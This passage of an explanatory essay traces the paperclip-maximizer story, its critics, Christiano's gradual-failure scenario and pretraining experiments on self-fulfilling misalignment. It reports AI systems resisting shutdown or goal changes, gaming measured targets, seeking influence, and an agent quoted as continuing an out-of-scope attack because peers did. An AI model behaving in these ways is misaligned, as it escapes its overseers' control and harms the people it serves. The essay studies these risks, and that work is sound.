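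The results are evidence against the idea, which many readers take from the paperclip story, that intelligent systems naturally pursue a goal single-mindedly. They are weaker evidence about outer alignment, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and thought none involved a seriously wrong objective. They divide bias into what are in effect an inner alignment part and an outer alignment part. Greater ability should shrink the inner part, along with the variance, but it does nothing to the outer part, so they worry that a wrong objective would eventually account for most of the error. By that reasoning, a more capable boat-racing program trained on the same points would crash less often and circle the lagoon more reliably.

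## How did the examples spread, and what did they lead people to overlook?

The paperclip story had circulated online for eleven years before it reached the general public in the summer of 2014, when Bostrom gave interviews about *Superintelligence*. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet jokes and catchphrases, dates LessWrong's wiki entry on the story to April 2009. In October 2010 somebody posted that entry to Reddit's programming forum, where it drew about 450 comments.

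The book brought these ideas to a much wider audience than the forums had. It became a *New York Times* best-seller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) describes the book as an attempt to bring philosophical rigour to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life.

### What the retellings changed

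In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the machine covers the Earth with factories and resists attempts to change its goal. In a 2014 interview with Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he added reasons for it to kill people. He said the AI would prefer a world without humans because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that it could make into paperclips. Know Your Meme prints this answer directly under its note on the 2003 paper, as if Bostrom had given it then.

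Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, made the escalation easier to follow. Her machine starts by collecting paperclips and improving its own algorithm, then buys and steals paperclips, and may eventually turn the Earth into a factory. But she described the danger as an agent that "lacks common sense" and blamed "bad programming". Bostrom expected a superintelligence to know what people had meant, so that kind of common sense would not help. The phrase "bad programming" suggests that a more careful programmer would have solved the problem.

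The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* describes a machine that turns the human race into paperclips and then leaves for other stars, and adds that "any mundane product will do". Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gave a reason for building such a machine by supposing that a paperclip company happens to be the first to discover how to make real AI. This makes the story more plausible, but it also encourages readers to imagine a careless factory owner, a misconception that the name "squiggle maximizer" was later meant to dispel.

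The game designer Frank Lantz changed the story most. According to Wired, he began *Universal Paperclips* to teach himself JavaScript, expected it to take a weekend, and spent nine months on it. He released it in October 2017. It is an incremental game, where the whole point is to make a number go up, and Lantz thought an AI making paperclips would suit that perfectly.

The player starts by making and selling paperclips. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* explains that the profits unlock upgrades that automate the work until the game almost plays itself. The "HypnoDrones", flying advertisements that work by an unexplained method, come later. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* (2017) notes that they put the whole world under the AI's control, and that self-copying space probes follow.

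In the game, the player is the AI, and things can go wrong without anyone making a mistake. People spend hours making as many paperclips as possible, even though they know the paperclips are worthless. Playing it is a good way to experience how someone can understand that a goal is pointless and still pursue it skilfully. The game is weaker as evidence about machines, because the players really want to be entertained and will close the browser tab when they get bored.

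### Why did paperclips travel further than smileys?

Nobody seems to have studied why the paperclip story spread more widely than the smiley-face story, but several explanations are plausible. The paperclip story can be told in one sentence, while the smiley-face story needs a second machine, the detector, and some explanation of how a program learns a category from pictures. The smiley-face story also comes in several versions, some with molecular smileys and others with paralysed faces. Paperclips are dull enough that listeners have no stake in them, and a count of paperclips worked well as the basis for a game.

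The smile examples got plenty of exposure, but people tend to classify such cases under the better-known name, the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom discussed both paralysed facial muscles and paperclips in an interview for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), and his examples in a TED talk released in April 2015 were smiles and a difficult mathematical problem. Know Your Meme lists the TED talk as a variation on the paperclip maximizer, and LessWrong's old wiki mentions Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiling faces in one sentence of its entry on paperclips.

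The paperclip example is more famous than the smiley-face example but less useful for understanding how developers train AI today. It doesn't include a proxy, because nobody in it wants paperclips as a stand-in for something else, and it doesn't include learning from examples. The smiley-face example includes both, and its detector works much like a reward model.

### Wouldn't such a clever machine know better?

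Salon's reporter heard Bostrom and thought the paperclip machine sounded "kind of dumb". He asked why a machine far cleverer than people would take them literally instead of understanding what they meant. Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that the story depends on people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. The AI would also have to be able to rewire human brains yet make elementary mistakes about its instructions. Pinker regarded the ability to balance conflicting goals as part of intelligence itself rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install.

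Pinker's point about the machine resembles Loosemore's, and the same reply applies. A machine can understand an instruction perfectly and still have a different goal. The paperclip machine also balances conflicting aims all the time, such as whether to spend steel on paperclips or on another factory. It settles every conflict by choosing whatever leads to more paperclips. Some of the retellings did invite Pinker's objection, though, by describing the machine as lacking common sense.

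The reply doesn't answer Pinker's point about the people. Developers do test their systems, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after noticing that it had made the chatbot too flattering. But tests can fail. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack. The agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Nobody had put these agents in charge of anything. The harm was tiny compared with the harm in the story, and people found out about it, which partly supports Pinker, but his assumption that testing comes safely before the danger looks less secure.

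Petersen offers a more careful argument for a similar conclusion. "Maximize paperclips" is a much vaguer goal than it seems. It doesn't specify whether a staple counts, or a paperclip 20 nanometres long, which is too small for any paper. If an object must have some chance of being used to clip paper, the machine would have to leave some paper and some people to use it. Petersen argues that because programmers could not settle all such questions in advance, a superintelligence would have to learn at least part of its final goal.

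But learning needs a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard looks like its real goal, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the machine fills in the details of its goal by making its beliefs and aims cohere, as people do when they work out what they really want from life. He thinks this reasoning could lead a superintelligence to behave ethically, since its beliefs would help shape its goals.

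He admits that coherence alone may not be enough, because somebody like the emperor Caligula could be perfectly coherent and still want as much suffering as possible. Similarly, it seems a machine could consistently decide that tiny paperclips count as paperclips and staples don't, without giving any weight to people. The argument is stronger for a goal that designers deliberately leave open, such as Bostrom's example of a goal written in an unread envelope, because the machine has a reason to find out what somebody meant.

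### Is the machine really a corporation?

In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that technology companies already pursue growth single-mindedly, regardless of the consequences. He suggested that Silicon Valley's leaders imagine superintelligence this way because they cannot picture anything powerful that doesn't act like their own companies. He thought that corporations, like the imagined machine, lack insight, which is the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing makes sense.

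Companies do resemble paperclip maximizers, since profit leaves out much of what people care about. The early stages of *Universal Paperclips* are about running a business. But if companies behave like paperclip maximizers, then something with a narrow goal and a lot of power can do serious harm, which is what the story was meant to show. Chiang's account of why executives believe the story also doesn't show that it is wrong, since people can believe true things for bad reasons.

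A company differs from the imagined machine in ways that make it easier to control. It depends on employees who can refuse, leave or talk to a journalist. It needs customers, and a court can fine it or break it up. Those limits would weaken if AI systems replaced the employees, so Chiang's comparison is a reason to worry about companies and AI in combination. Großmann cites research in which organisations made up of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

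Chiang's most useful point is that a story about a future machine with a mad goal lets its teller talk about dangerous technology without mentioning what his own company is doing now. He is criticizing how people use the story, so his point holds whether or not the machine is possible.

### Many systems instead of one

The popular versions have one machine with one goal and no serious opponent. In the interview where he described the paperclips, Bostrom also told Miles about a slower transition with many AI systems of roughly equal ability. Digital minds could copy themselves in a minute, so there might soon be so many of them that competition would push wages below what a human needs to live on. People could die out without any machine deciding to kill them. This scenario is much harder to retell, and it did not become famous.

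Paul Christiano described another alternative in a 2019 essay, "What Failure Looks Like". He expected machine learning to make people much better at achieving goals they can measure, and to help much less with goals they can't. For example, he expected it to help more with lowering the number of reported crimes than with preventing crime, and more with raising people's reported satisfaction than with helping them live well.

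Christiano imagined society gradually losing the ability to steer, with no single moment at which anything takes over. Suppose a city uses an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and burglaries fall. Later it finds that reports also fall when the form takes an hour to fill in. The figures keep improving, so the city gives the system a bigger budget, and other cities copy it. Something similar happens with the systems that manage schools, hospitals and investments, each of which looks successful by its own measure. The officials who might notice a problem rely on figures that other systems produce.

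This is the smiley-face problem without a galaxy full of smiley faces, and it fits the experiments on reward models. Preventing it would take different measures from those needed in the paperclip story. Designers could improve each system a little and still have the problem, because much of it comes from institutions that reward good numbers.

The second half of Christiano's essay describes something closer to the older fear, although critics of the paperclip story sometimes present the essay as a complete replacement for that story. He thought training might also produce systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well, and that many of these might fail together during a crisis, when people could no longer do without them. His account of slow failure also has a weakness, because if the harm builds up over years, people have years to notice that the burglary figures don't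 match their experience and to change the measure. Whether they would depends on how well they can still check the figures independently.

Großmann makes the general complaint most directly, arguing that researchers usually treat alignment as a property of an individual system, whereas much of the harm may come from interactions among many systems, people and institutions. Systems that are each aligned can still behave badly as a group. He also argues that AI may change the values people judge it by. For example, people who spend years talking to AI systems may become more willing to let them make decisions. Examples with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, hide this possibility because the people in them want the same thing throughout.

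His conclusion that alignment is not solvable rests partly on proofs that no general procedure can verify every system in every situation. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow problems can be solvable. Engineers do verify some important computer programs, even though they can't verify every possible one.

### Did the examples shape the field?

Researchers who study the AI safety community have good evidence that *Superintelligence* mattered, but much less evidence about the influence of its examples. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have become one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this community sustains itself through online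 forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Their article opens with a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and goes to work for a company that builds language models. The student is invented, but the researchers say the path is close to a real one. The story suggests how a shared set of examples could introduce people to the field and signal that they belong to it. But it doesn't show that the paperclips persuaded anybody. Testing that would require asking people what changed their minds, or comparing people who met the field through different examples.

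In 2014 Bostrom thought that perhaps six people were working full time on controlling superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research, and it connects such spending to the belief that superintelligence threatens human survival. Some of the field's growth must be due to the arguments that the paperclip example illustrates. But AI also became far more capable over the same period, which would have attracted money to safety research even without the example.

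Critics say the field's priorities suffered. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the unstated assumptions behind warnings of catastrophe. They want less attention paid to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI becomes part of society, which they regard as the precondition for any future AI might have. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky fits that description because it had no referee.

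The argument outside the field was not much better. Khatchadourian found that both sides came across as caricatures because they were arguing on blogs and in the popular press. One AI executive called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", and the technologist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the whole debate was really about religion. The paperclip example probably made such dismissals easier because it was so odd.

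Not everyone in the field has the paperclip picture in mind. A researcher interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) and found that many saw takeover by a misaligned AI as the main threat, but also found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to establish how common either opinion is, but the interviews show that people can join this community without accepting its best-known story.

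### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes two decades of argument about AI turning on people. If a model learns from these arguments that AI systems seek power and resist being switched off, it may behave that way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. The models differed in what they read about AI:

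- One read ordinary web text.
- One read the same kind of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-humans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter caught about 9 per cent of the main training data.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AIs misbehave.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AIs behave well.

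Another AI model wrote 4,174 test questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers a good action and a bad one that would help with many possible goals, as instrumental convergence suggests. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The invented documents covered the same situations as the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, with thousands for each question. Tice and colleagues wrote none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so those test whether a lesson carries over to new situations.

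The table gives the share of bad choices before any training as an assistant:

| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad stories do harm is weaker. Random guessing would produce the bad choice about half the time, so 51 per cent is no worse than chance, and the extra bad stories made no difference to the textbook questions. The filtered model did better than the one trained on ordinary text, but the filter removed many kinds of writing about AI, so the result can't show what any particular kind of story contributed, let alone the paperclip maximizer.

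Tice and colleagues then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra bad stories now did better than the one that had read ordinary text, the opposite of what we would expect from the self-fulfilling idea. The harm from bad stories lasted through the assistant training only when the models read them near the end of their initial training.

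The models were small and answered only written questions with two options, and the researchers had the resources for only one full training run per condition. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act. Adding the good stories lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The result gives no strong reason to stop discussing how AI could go wrong. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered a harmful action, explained why it was tempting, and decided against it. A model trained on almost no text about AI handled these choices worse than one trained on such examples. Writers who worry about the effect of their stories might do more good by adding better ones than by keeping quiet. A group called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI for some of the experiments.

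It is uncertain how long the benefit lasts. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an existing language model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many tokens on the subject. Its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Tice and colleagues found that their effect persisted after training on more than two million conversations, but their models had been trained on millions of documents, starting at the beginning of training.
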